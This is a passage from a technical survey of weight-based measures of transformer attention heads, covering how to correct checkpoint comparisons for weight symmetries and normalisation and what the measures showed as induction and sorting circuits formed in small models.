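| change in singular vectors, mathematics compared with ordinary text | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| size of the weight change, mathematics compared with ordinary text | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| KS distance of the head's spectrum from a power law | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| random order | 0 | 0 |

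Ranking heads by their spectra was barely better than ranking them at random. Two other criteria that use only weights did much better, but they compare checkpoints before and after training on different data. The results are about how important heads are for a broad skill, and a head could matter for that skill without belonging to any known circuit. The test also covers only one property of the spectrum, how well a power law fits it, so another property might work better.

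The clearest case of a drop in rank coinciding with a known mechanism comes from a toy problem. Yunis trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Models trained on this task show grokking, which means they fit the training examples early and much later, quite suddenly, begin to solve new ones. The effective rank of all the matrices fell at the same time as the loss on new examples.

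Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already worked out that such a model represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies and uses them to do the addition. Each frequency needs only two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so a solution with few frequencies has low rank. This explains why rank should fall as the mechanism forms. But the explanation comes from the earlier reverse engineering, not from the spectrum, and Yunis measured whole matrices rather than heads. He found the same simultaneous drop in a 12-layer network without attention that classifies handwritten digits, where he notes that such reverse engineering is difficult. Researchers have also tracked the rank of individual circuits in small list-sorting transformers.

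## What must be corrected before two checkpoints can be compared?

Comparing raw matrices between two checkpoints can give the wrong answer about whether a head's function has changed. A head's weights can change without changing what the head does. A head can also start to read different directions while its own matrices stay the same, because the normalisation in front of them has changed.

### Different weights, same head

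An invertible matrix G applied to W_Q and its inverse transpose applied to W_K cancel in the QK matrix:

(G W_Q)^T (G^(−T) W_K) = W_Q^T G^T G^(−T) W_K = W_Q^T W_K

Suppose a head has two dimensions, W_Q and W_K are both the identity, and G is the diagonal matrix diag(10, 1).

| Matrix | Before | After | Stable rank before | Stable rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 1) | 2 | 1.01 |
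| W_K | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 1) | 2 | 1.01 |
| W_QK | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The effective rank of W_Q falls from 2 to 1.36, and its 99% energy rank falls from 2 to 1. On a plot of W_Q, the head seems to have lost one of its two directions, but every attention score is unchanged. Replacing W_O with W_O H^(−1) and W_V with H W_V likewise leaves the OV matrix unchanged.

| Unaffected by G and H | Affected |
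|---|---|
| norm, singular values and eigenvalues of W_QK and W_OV | norms and singular values of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O alone |
| directional fraction | stable, effective and energy rank of a single factor |
| composition score | simplified composition score |
| projection kernel | cosines between two query or key vectors |

The projection kernel doesn't change when W_Q is replaced by G W_Q, because the rows of both matrices span the same subspace. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point and gives the general rule that if a quantity changes when the weights change but the model's function doesn't, it describes those particular weights and not the function.

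They also answer the objection that training did produce these weights and not some equivalent set. They accept that the geometry of the weights is a fact about that training run, but they want to see it recur across seeds and runs before anyone claims more. Ndubuaku and colleagues partly meet this demand, since they found that query and key ranks levelled off early in every model they trained. This is evidence about how training proceeds, and weaker evidence about when heads' attention patterns stabilize.

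*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that two standard attention layers computing the same function can differ only by the differences already described and the order of their heads, provided that all the factors have full rank and no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix. Head order needs no correction between checkpoints from the same training run, because heads keep their numbers throughout the run.

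### How much freedom remains in practice?

Rotary encoding rules out most choices of G, because G must commute with the rotations. Tran and colleagues show that G must therefore act on each rotary pair separately, by a rotation and a scaling. For d_head = 128, G then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. In Pythia-410m, only 16 of a head's 64 dimensions are rotary. G is unrestricted on the other 48, so it has 2,320 free numbers out of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict H in any of these models, because it isn't applied to values.

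The stable rank of W_Q can still change under the restriction. The restriction rules out G = diag(10, 1) for a single pair, but it allows G = diag(10, 10, 1, 1) for two pairs, which lowers the stable rank of a 4 × 4 identity matrix from 4 to 2.02.

Weight decay narrows the choice in another way. It penalises ‖W_Q‖_F² + ‖W_K‖_F², which in the example above rises from 4 to about 102. For a given QK matrix, the sum is smallest when

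W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T

If weight decay fully balanced W_Q and W_K, the singular values of each would be the square roots of those of W_QK. Only rotations and reflections of the head's internal dimensions would still be free, and these don't affect singular values. The spectrum of W_Q would then be as well defined as that of W_QK.

The paired projections in real checkpoints seem fairly close to balanced in overall size. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, found that balancing them in eight public checkpoints required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. But multiplying a whole matrix by one number doesn't change its stable rank, so this result supports comparing norms more than comparing spectra. To use W_Q alone, one can compare W_Q W_Q^T with W_K W_K^T at each checkpoint. If the two grow more alike over training, some of the change in W_Q's rank may just be weight decay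 evening out the factors.

Weight decay also changes the product W_QK itself. For a given W_QK, the smallest possible penalty is twice the sum of its singular values, which tends to push weak singular values to zero. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) averages over all factor pairs with the same product instead of taking the smallest penalty, and finds the same penalty for large singular values but an ordinary squared penalty near zero. Experiments in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) confirmed that weight decay substantially lowers the rank of both W_QK and W_OV, and that this can harm language models. A fall in the product's rank is therefore a real change in the head, but it need not mean that a circuit is forming.

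Kim notes that some compression methods rescale or rotate weights without changing what the model computes, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations between W_V and W_O that make the weights easier to store at low precision. So a compressed release of a model shouldn't be used as the last point in a series of original checkpoints.

The same freedom affects gradients, which researchers often use to rank heads by importance. Kim rescaled the heads of a text classifier without changing its predictions, then removed the 22 heads that ranked lowest by gradient. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of these heads, and the two pruned models had accuracies of 94.84% and 50.92%. A gradient ranking must therefore also be corrected before it can safely be used to check a weight-based one.

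### Folding the gain, centring and moving the biases

GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before each attention layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. The stored W_K acts on the result, so the effect of the residual stream on the head's keys depends on γ as well as W_K.

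For example, a head's W_K might read equally from two coordinates, along (1, 1), while an earlier head writes only to the second. The squared cosine between the read and write directions is 0.5. If the gain is 10 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, the later head effectively reads along (10, 1), and the squared cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the corrections. D is the matrix with γ on its diagonal, and C = I − (1/d_model) 1 1^T is the centring matrix, which subtracts the mean.

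1. Fold the gain and the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that read: W_K becomes W_K D C, and likewise for W_Q and W_V.
2. Fold β into the biases: b_K becomes b_K + W_K β, and likewise for the query and value biases.
3. Centre the matrix that writes: W_O becomes C W_O. The next LayerNorm discards the mean anyway.

Centring twice is the same as centring once, so after step 1, step 3 can't change the numerator of a composition score, only the norm of W_OV in the denominator. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean, so for these Li folds in the gain but doesn't centre.

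The normalisation's division by the standard deviation can't be folded into the weights. If the embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream doubled, this division would cancel the change almost exactly. The raw norm of W_QK(2) W_OV(1) would double, but the composition score would stay the same.

Biases need more care than a change of matrix. With biases included, the score between positions i and j is

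x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T b_K

In a model without rotary encoding, the terms with b_K have the same value for every position j, so the softmax cancels them. The bias term b_Q^T W_K x_j remains. It raises the attention scores of some tokens whatever the query is, and W_QK doesn't contain it. Elhage and colleagues note that the weights can include biases if the residual stream has an extra dimension that always equals one.

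Rotary encoding prevents the cancellation because the rotation between the query and the key depends on their distance. Even b_Q^T b_K then varies with distance, so a head could attend more to the previous token through its biases alone. Because attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the same vector, W_O b_V, at every position and can be folded into the output bias.

### How much do composition scores change?

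Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both their measures on GPT-2 small before and after these corrections, which don't affect the model's predictions. They then counted how many of the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each input stayed in the top 20.

| Input of the later head | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| query | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| key | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| value | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
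| all | 16 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

They also correlated the scores before and after for all 16 pairings of weight types. The projection kernel's correlations averaged 0.989. The composition score's lowest correlation was 0.546, for the pairing of an earlier head's key weights with a later head's output weights, which isn't one of the three kinds of composition.

The raw composition score leaves out the gain, which is part of the model, so much of this change may be the correction of an error, though Yamagiwa and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the score. The projection kernel would also fall from 0.5 to 0.01 in the two-coordinate example. Its stability was found in GPT-2 small, and other models might have more uneven gains.

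Preprocessing may also help explain why the composition score did so much better in Li's test than in the one by Yamagiwa and colleagues. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran their main comparison on the original weights of GPT-2 small, while Li used folded weights. Running both tests on folded weights would show how much of the gap comes from preprocessing.

Gains usually start at 1 and move away from it during training, so the error from omitting them in the raw score is small at first and can grow. A curve of raw scores across checkpoints may therefore show a trend that comes partly from the missing gains.

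A software upgrade can introduce a similar break. TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use to load models, applied the corrections by default in version 2.16.1. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 3.0.0, from April 2026, added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the corrections, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader. The same analysis could therefore give different composition scores after an upgrade.

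### A baseline for each checkpoint

The usual random baseline for composition scores, from Elhage and colleagues, uses random matrices that match only the shapes of the model's matrices. Shapes don't change during training, so the baseline is one fixed number. That number remains the correct mean for chance scores, but the scores spread more widely around it as a few directions come to dominate each head.

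If each head in GPT-2 small came to use two equally strong directions, the number of unrelated pairs scoring more than twice the baseline would rise from almost none to 29. If each head came to use only one direction, the number would rise to about 430. A count of "connected" pairs could therefore rise from near zero to hundreds even if no heads had aligned with each other.

The mean baseline for the imaginary share of a QK matrix's eigenvalues changes with the matrix's singular values. A matrix with one nonzero singular value, s u v^T, has a single nonzero eigenvalue, s (u · v), which is real. Its imaginary share is therefore zero for any choice of directions, while the average baseline in GPT-2 small is 0.61. If 0.61 were used as a fixed baseline, a head whose singular values had only become more concentrated would appear to have lost rotational structure.

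Li's matched baseline avoids both problems. It decomposes each head's matrix as Σ s_i u_i v_i^T, keeps the singular values s_i, and replaces the u_i and v_i with random sets of perpendicular unit vectors. Repeating this many times gives a mean and standard deviation for a head with those singular values. For a composition score, it does this to both heads.

In the final Pythia-410m checkpoint, the median head's imaginary share was 11 standard deviations below its matched baseline. More uneven spectra therefore don't fully explain the fall that Li observed in most heads. The strongest previous-token heads ranged from 0.1 standard deviations below their baselines to 5.0 above. In Pythia-1.4B, the median for these heads was 3.7 standard deviations below baseline, compared with 13.9 below for heads in general.

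A head's rank among the other heads in its checkpoint is also useful, but it can change even when the head doesn't. If a head's score stays at 0.61 while the median falls from 0.61 to 0.40, the head rises from the middle of the ranking to near the top. Reporting both the rank and the distance from the baseline shows which heads themselves changed.

A matched baseline can't test a rank measure, because it keeps the singular values and so reproduces the measured rank exactly. A suitable comparison is to shuffle the entries of the matrix, as Borodin and colleagues did. For the projection kernel, the baseline depends only on d_head and d_model, so it is the same at every checkpoint.

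Step 0 tests the whole calculation, because the weights are still random and every measure should equal its baseline. Li found this in Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m. The median imaginary share was 0.61, half of each head's rotary weight was in the imaginary parts, and K-composition was at its baseline.

The test does not detect a common mistake in handling Pythia, which stores queries, keys and values in a single fused matrix. Code that splits this matrix in the wrong places still produces random matrices at step 0. Finding the error requires running a trained checkpoint briefly and comparing the model's attention scores with those calculated from the weights. In Li's check, the two sets of scores agreed to within 0.0001 for models with learned positions. For rotary models, he compared only each position's score with itself.

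### Heads that share or normalise their keys

Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of four query heads shares one W_K and one W_V, so the model has 1,024 heads but only 256 key matrices. Combining each query matrix with its group's key matrix still gives a W_QK as exact as in any rotary model. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that this sharing reduces the freedom to rotate queries and keys from one rotation per head to one per group.

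Sharing W_K across a group of query heads also changes the balance condition. The weight decay penalty is now smallest when the sum of W_Q W_Q^T over the group equals W_K W_K^T. If the group has four query matrices of equal norm, W_K then has twice the norm of each, so a norm ratio of two is expected.

The heads in a group aren't independent observations either. Li reports that differences between groups account for 55% to 79% of the variance in Llama. If we treat these shares as correlations within a group, the 1,024 heads carry about as much information as 300 to 390 independent ones.

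Other models normalise the queries and keys themselves. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 do this for each head, and OLMo 2 does it across all the heads in a layer. Leaving out rotary encoding and constants, the score with per-head normalisation is

x_i^T W_Q^T D_q D_k W_K x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

where D_q and D_k hold the learned gains. These gains belong in the QK matrix, but the lengths in the denominator depend on the input. The query's length affects all of its scores equally. The key's length can change which position wins: raw scores of 4 and 3 with key lengths of 4 and 2 become 1 and 1.5. The matrix still gives the sign of each score correctly, but not the order of the positions.

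Normalisation helps weight-based work because it prevents G from stretching some directions more than others, which would change vector lengths in a way that depends on the input. The singular values of W_Q are then well defined up to a common factor, so the query spectra that Borodin and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 are easier to interpret than those from GPT-2. OLMo 2 also normalises the output of each attention layer instead of its input, so the gain from that normalisation belongs in W_O.

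DeepSeek-V2 introduced compressed key-value attention, usually called multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also use. One matrix, W_D, compresses the residual stream, and each head expands the result into its own keys and values with matrices W_UK and W_UV. The head's effective key matrix is W_UK W_D, but its product with the query matrices is inexact because the model normalises the compressed vector before expanding it. A separate rotary key, shared by all heads in a layer, adds a second part to the attention score.

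In DeepSeek-V3, the compression reduces 7,168 dimensions to 512, and each of the 128 heads maps these to 128. All the heads in a layer therefore read their non-rotary keys from the same 512-dimensional subspace. Two randomly oriented heads would have a projection kernel of 128²/512 = 32 between their key subspaces, compared with 128²/7,168 ≈ 2.3 if they could read from all 7,168 dimensions. Every pair in the layer would look closely related against the usual baseline of 2.3.

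### A procedure for a series of checkpoints

1. Load the original weights of every checkpoint with the same software version, and split them into heads. With grouped queries, give each head its group's W_K and W_V.
2. Fold in the gains at the place where the model applies them. Centre only if the model uses LayerNorm, and keep the query and key biases for separate inspection.
3. Form W_QK and W_OV for each head, and take singular values from these products instead of from their factors. In rotary models, also calculate the imaginary parts that W_QK leaves out.
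4. At one trained checkpoint, compare attention scores calculated from the weights with the model's own.
5. Calculate a matched baseline for every head or pair at every checkpoint. For rank measures, shuffle the entries instead.
6. Check that step 0 agrees with the baselines before looking at any later checkpoint.
7. Plot each measure's distance from its baseline, in standard deviations, next to the head's rank within the checkpoint.

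## What do the measures show as circuits form in small models?

Several studies from 2024 and 2025 plotted weight-based measures over the training of transformers with one or two attention layers. These models have so few heads that researchers can check each one by other means and see what the measures respond to.

### K-composition in a two-layer language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. The model has eight heads per layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

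They divided the training run into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), ending each stage where the LLC curve levels off. The LLC is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. To estimate it at a checkpoint, they sampled weights near the saved values and measured how much the loss rose on average. This requires running the model on text many times, so the LLC isn't a weight-based measure.

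| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | the model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | it starts to use position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | attention to the previous token rises in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | no significant change found |

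LM3 and LM4 both form the familiar induction circuit. L0H1 and L0H4 in the first layer become previous-token heads, and L1H6 and L1H7 in the second layer become induction heads. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, as for GPT-2 small.

Hoogland and colleagues see the first signs of composition in LM2. K-composition between the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads rises in LM3 and LM4. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fall. The model also gets better at using context during LM4, as measured by the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

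The falling scores aren't entirely separate evidence, because normalisation limits how large a later head's scores can be in total. Suppose the eight first-layer heads write with equal strength into eight perpendicular subspaces of 32 dimensions, which together fill the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. The squared K-composition score with each first-layer head is 1/32 of the share of the later head's key-reading that falls in that head's subspace, and the eight shares add up to one.

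| Key-reading of the later head | Score with each previous-token head | Score with each of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly over all eight | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| split between the two previous-token heads | 0.125 | 0 |

When the two scores double, the other six must fall to zero. In a real model the embeddings also occupy part of the residual stream and the heads' subspaces overlap, so the trade-off is looser. The value 0.0625 is also the random baseline for this model, 1/√256. Hoogland and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract this baseline, so readers should compare each score on their curves with 0.0625, not zero.

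Hoogland and colleagues identified the circuit's first-layer heads by their composition scores, so the curves for those heads were likely to end high. Choosing heads this way doesn't determine when the curves rise, which makes the timing more informative than the final height. The LLC stages recurred in five runs with different random seeds, with more variation late in training, whereas the published composition curves follow the heads of a single run.

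In the same study, Hoogland and colleagues made a simpler weight measurement, using only the table of position vectors to find the direction along which they vary most. By step 6,400, near the end of LM2, this direction accounted for 94.2% of the variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The position vectors therefore lay close to a line, perhaps a curved one, so neighbouring positions had similar vectors. This similarity fits Li's explanation of previous-token heads with nearly symmetric QK matrices. The timing is also consistent with an ablation in which setting the position vectors to zero made almost no difference to the loss until the end of LM1.

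### A second circuit in the same model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) later returned to this model and estimated each head's complexity separately by letting only that head's weights vary when estimating the LLC. Heads of the same type had similar curves over training, and an automatic clustering of the curves reproduced the types that the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour.

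Eleven of the 16 heads mostly helped to predict memorised sequences, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams. These sequences may have gaps, as in "prevent … from". The other five were previous-token heads, induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. Five of the multigram heads were in the first layer and six in the second. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher complexity, while the two induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low complexity.

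K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and began to rise again in LM4. At that point, composition between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads started to fall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two layers first memorise simple multigrams independently. They also conclude that the first-layer heads then lose some of these multigrams and start to support the second-layer heads, which begin to handle harder patterns such as nested brackets.

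The 30 pairs of multigram heads are not 30 independent observations. Each first-layer head's scores with the six second-layer heads rose together, and all six scores are computed from that first-layer head's OV matrix. If the six second-layer heads read from similar directions, one change in what the first-layer head writes could raise all six scores.

Path patching gives stronger evidence for one of these connections. This method replaces a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. Wang and colleagues used it to replace the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages in the input to L1H5, a head that matches brackets. On text with nested brackets, this raised the loss, starting at about the time they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. On text without nesting, it did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

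This test covers one of the six second-layer heads. It also changes the whole input of L1H5, so it can't show whether the link runs through the keys, as a K-composition score would imply, or through the queries or values. LLC curves and ablations had already pointed to cooperation between the layers, and Wang and colleagues used the composition scores to corroborate it, not to find the circuit.

The complexity measure also distinguished the two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7. Their complexity was almost the same at the end of training, but when Wang and colleagues estimated it on computer code, the value for L1H6 was much higher. Judging by the text each head helped most to predict, L1H6 was also more involved in patterns of punctuation and special characters. L1H7 formed several thousand steps earlier. A composition score is calculated without text, so it can't show what kind of text a head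 specialises in.

### A copying task with one head per layer

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, avoided having to choose heads by training a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLP layers. Each training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, and a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears in it twice, among other random tokens. The model should predict the second copy. Some tokens are much more frequent than others in training, so a model can improve a little just by predicting the frequent ones.

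Song and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to copy, using sequences from a different distribution in which all tokens are equally frequent and the repeated segment has 25 tokens. A one-layer model still failed this test after 20,000 steps, and its predictions matched the overall token frequencies almost exactly. The two-layer model began the same way, but around step 2,000 it abruptly learned to copy on both kinds of sequence.

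Two measures of the weights rose sharply at the same time. Both concern the link from the first head's output to the second head's keys, W = W_QK(2) W_OV(1). The diagonal score compares the diagonal entries of W with all its entries:

diagonal score = (mean of W_ii − mean of all W_ij) / standard deviation of all W_ij

A high score means that W resembles a positive multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, as the matching step of an induction circuit requires. When the mean of all the entries is close to zero, the score is approximately

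trace(W) / ‖W‖_F

The diagonal score is therefore closely related to the eigenvalue tests and, unlike a composition score, depends on sign.

The composition score has a more basic problem in this model. With one head per layer, d_head and d_model are both 64, so a head can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. The table shows some simple cases.

| W_QK of the second head | W_OV of the first head | Composition score | Diagonal score |
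|---|---|---|---|
| identity | identity | 0.125 | 7.94 |
| identity | minus identity | 0.125 | −7.94 |
| random | random | about 0.125 | about 0 |

A perfect match, a perfect mismatch and pure noise all get the same composition score. Only uneven singular values could move the score away from 0.125. The projection kernel wouldn't distinguish the three cases either, since two subspaces that both fill the whole residual stream always overlap completely. The diagonal score separates them clearly. For random matrices its standard deviation is about 0.125, while its maximum is √63 ≈ 7.94.

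The second measure, the subspace matching score, uses only the strongest directions. Song and colleagues take the 10 directions that the second head's QK matrix reads most strongly on the key side, which are the top right singular vectors of W_QK(2), and put them in the columns of U. The columns of V are the 10 directions that the first head writes most strongly, the top left singular vectors of W_OV(1). Then

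subspace matching score = largest singular value of U^T V

This is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two 10-dimensional subspaces. It equals 1 whenever the subspaces share even one direction. The projection kernel sums the squared cosines of all the principal angles.

The score takes the best of many possible matches, so even random subspaces can score high. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, the largest cosine is typically about 0.67. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small it would be about 0.2, so a score of 0.6 would be no higher than chance in the copying model but well above chance in GPT-2 small. Song and colleagues report similar results when they average over directions instead of taking the maximum, so the jump probably didn't come from a chance match between one pair of directions.

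They also tested the match with the model's own token embeddings. For each token, they checked whether its embedding scored highest with itself through W. This ratio needs no text either, because the embeddings are part of the checkpoint. As printed, however, the formula compares each token only with itself and lower-numbered tokens, which makes the test easier for tokens near the start of the vocabulary.

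The model uses rotary encoding in both layers, so the static matrix W_QK leaves out part of the attention score between different positions. Measured attention includes that part. After training, the first head attended to the previous token even in completely random sequences, and the second attended to the token the model should copy.

The result depends on the variety of the training data. In another experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. As they reduced the pool from 1,000 segments to 750, the model needed more steps to learn the general rule. With fewer than 740, it didn't learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With a small pool, the model could still memorise the segments and make few errors on the training distribution, so a drop in the training loss doesn't imply that the copying circuit has formed.

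Song and colleagues found similar jumps in a two-layer model with MLP layers and in attention-only models of two sizes, one with four layers of four heads each and the other with eight layers of eight heads each. They also intervened on the corresponding matrices in large pretrained models.

### Nineteen numbers in place of the weights

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) designed a model in which a few numbers describe every weight. Its input is a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model has to output that item's label. Like Song and colleagues, they used two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, but changed the architecture in two ways.

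First, each layer has one merged QK matrix and no value or output matrix, so a head copies the vectors it attends to. Second, the model appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. If D is the length of an item vector, the stream grows from 2D numbers per position to 4D and then 8D. The item at a position, its position vector and everything the heads have copied there stay in separate parts of the stream.

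The model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, are enough to describe all the weights throughout training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, and that rotating all the item vectors, all the labels or all the position vectors leaves that distribution unchanged.

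The argument rests on this symmetry. Let G be the gradient for a block of weights that compares items with items. Since a rotation or reflection E of the item vectors doesn't change the data distribution, it can't change the average gradient either, and so

E G E^T = G for every E

If E reverses one axis, the off-diagonal entries of G in that row and column change sign, so they must all be zero. If E swaps two axes, it also swaps two diagonal entries, so these must be equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity, and a block that starts at zero stays a multiple of the identity. Blocks that compare positions have a second number, for a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position. In total, there are 3 pseudo-parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

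In practice, only three of the 19 become large, and together they form an induction circuit.

| Pseudo-parameter | Layer | Effect when large |
|---|---|---|
| α_3 | first attention layer | each label attends to the item before it |
| β_2 | second attention layer | the final item attends to the label that has copied a matching item |
| γ_3 | output layer | the model outputs the label it attended to |

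Muşat and colleagues then trained the model with the other 16 fixed at zero. The three remaining numbers and the loss followed nearly the same curves as before, but slightly faster. In this setting, the circuit can form without any contribution from the rest of the model.

Here the weights can be read without ambiguity. The size of β_2 gives the strength of the link, and its sign shows whether the head attends more or less to matches. In an ordinary transformer, measuring these would require a composition score and a separate eigenvalue test. W_Q and W_K are merged, so they cannot vary while their product stays the same. The parts of the residual stream are kept separate, so the directions that carry a copied item are already known. The symmetry of the data guarantees that one number describes a whole block.

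Muşat and colleagues first trained a standard two-layer transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions. To express its weights in terms of tokens and positions, they had to multiply them by the token and position embeddings, and by the versions of those embeddings that each head writes. The first layer's matrix then had large entries just off the diagonal, linking each position to the one before, and the second layer's had large entries on the diagonal, linking each token to its copy. The random starting weights and training samples left some noise. A language model would be much harder to describe this way, because words aren't interchangeable and a block of weights can treat every pair of words differently.

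Muşat and colleagues count each of the three pseudo-parameters as having emerged when it first exceeds 1/2. They prove, under further assumptions, that γ_3 emerges first, followed by β_2 and then α_3. They also prove, under the same assumptions, that when the list length N is large, γ_3 emerges after a time proportional to N and the other two after times proportional to N², so doubling the length of a long list roughly quadruples the time the circuit needs.

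Even an untrained head averages over the whole context. This average includes the correct label, so the output layer can learn from it at once. The average also contains a weak trace of each label's own item, which is enough for the second layer to start matching. The first layer gets a strong gradient to attend to the right item only after this matching begins.

The layer that acts as the previous-token head is therefore the last to emerge here, whereas in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, attention to the previous token rose before the induction heads appeared. The difference in task probably explains this. In ordinary text, attending to the previous token helps predict common sequences, so a head can learn to do it long before any induction head uses the result. It doesn't help in this way with lists of random items and labels. The parts of a circuit may therefore form in a different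 order in a minimal model than in a language model, even if the finished circuits are the same.

### Circuit rank in a list-sorting model

The other 2025 study, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), tracked rank instead of composition. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer attention-only model to sort lists of 10 different numbers between 0 and 50. The model has two heads with d_head = 48 and a residual stream of 96 dimensions. The algorithm was known from earlier work by McDougall. The QK circuit makes each number attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than it, and the OV circuit copies that number to the output.

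Urdshals and Urdshals define circuit rank as the sum of the ranks of the QK and OV circuits, both written in terms of tokens using the embedding and unembedding tables. An untrained circuit has rank 48, so the four circuits in the two heads start with a total rank of 4 × 48 = 192. They compared circuit rank with the loss and the LLC during training.

| Stage | Loss | LLC | Circuit rank | What the OV circuits copy |
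|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial learning | falls steeply | rises | constant | a diagonal begins to form |
| overlapping heads | nearly flat | nearly flat | constant | both heads copy partly the same numbers |
| vocabulary splitting | falls again | falls | falls | each head copies its own ranges of numbers |

Circuit rank doesn't change while the model learns to sort. It falls only when the heads divide the numbers between them, so in this model it tracks when a working circuit becomes simpler, not when the circuit forms.

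A fall in circuit rank isn't specific even as a sign of simplification. The rank also fell in a model with only one head, which has no other head to share the numbers with. In a two-head model without LayerNorm, weight decay reduced the rank considerably while the model still sorted with only 20% accuracy. The LLC in that model began to fall only later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. This division doesn't depend on weight decay, because it also appeared, though less clearly, in training without weight decay.

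Rank can also miss a change of function. When the mean gap between numbers in the training lists was about 2.2 instead of 4.7, the two heads first split the numbers between them but then changed roles. One head began copying all the numbers, and the other developed a negative diagonal in its OV circuit, which lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found a similar head in GPT-2 and named its behaviour copy suppression. Removing the suppressing head from the sorting model left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly.

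In a model with three heads, one head switched from copying to suppression at around step 5,900, but neither the LLC nor circuit rank showed the switch. Rank, like other measures based on singular values, doesn't depend on sign. The diagonal of the OV circuit, which comes from the same weights, shows the switch directly.

Urdshals and Urdshals also divided the weight norm of the weaker head by that of all the heads. At the end of training, this ratio fell into separate ranges for models that split the numbers, models with a suppressing head, and models in which one head did nearly all the sorting. Which type developed depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. When the mean gaps were similar, lists with the most varied gaps led to splitting, and lists with the least varied gaps led to sorting by one head.

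The weights also reflect the size of the gaps between numbers. To choose the nearest larger number, the QK circuit's scores must fall as the numbers get larger, and faster when the numbers are close together. Urdshals and Urdshals measured this slope relative to the overall size of the weights, averaging over parts of the circuit according to how often the training lists used them. The relative slope multiplied by the mean gap stayed near 0.5 while the mean gap varied about tenfold. Defining this measure requires knowing how the model sorts.

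Across three seeds of the standard two-head model, the number of ranges into which the heads divided the numbers varied by at most one, and the other results held.

### Few heads, known algorithms and no MLP layers

The number of possible connections is one clear difference between these models and the public language models where others have since looked for the same circuits.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP layers | Pairs of an earlier and a later head |
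|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | 2 | 8 | no | 64 |
| Song and colleagues, main model | 2 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Muşat and colleagues | 2 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Urdshals and Urdshals, main model | 1 | 2 | no | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | yes | 9,504 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | yes | 70,656 |

When a model has only one pair of heads, any change in the score concerns the right heads, but with 64 pairs a few scores can be misleading by chance. That is still far fewer than the hundreds of misleading scores possible in GPT-2 small.

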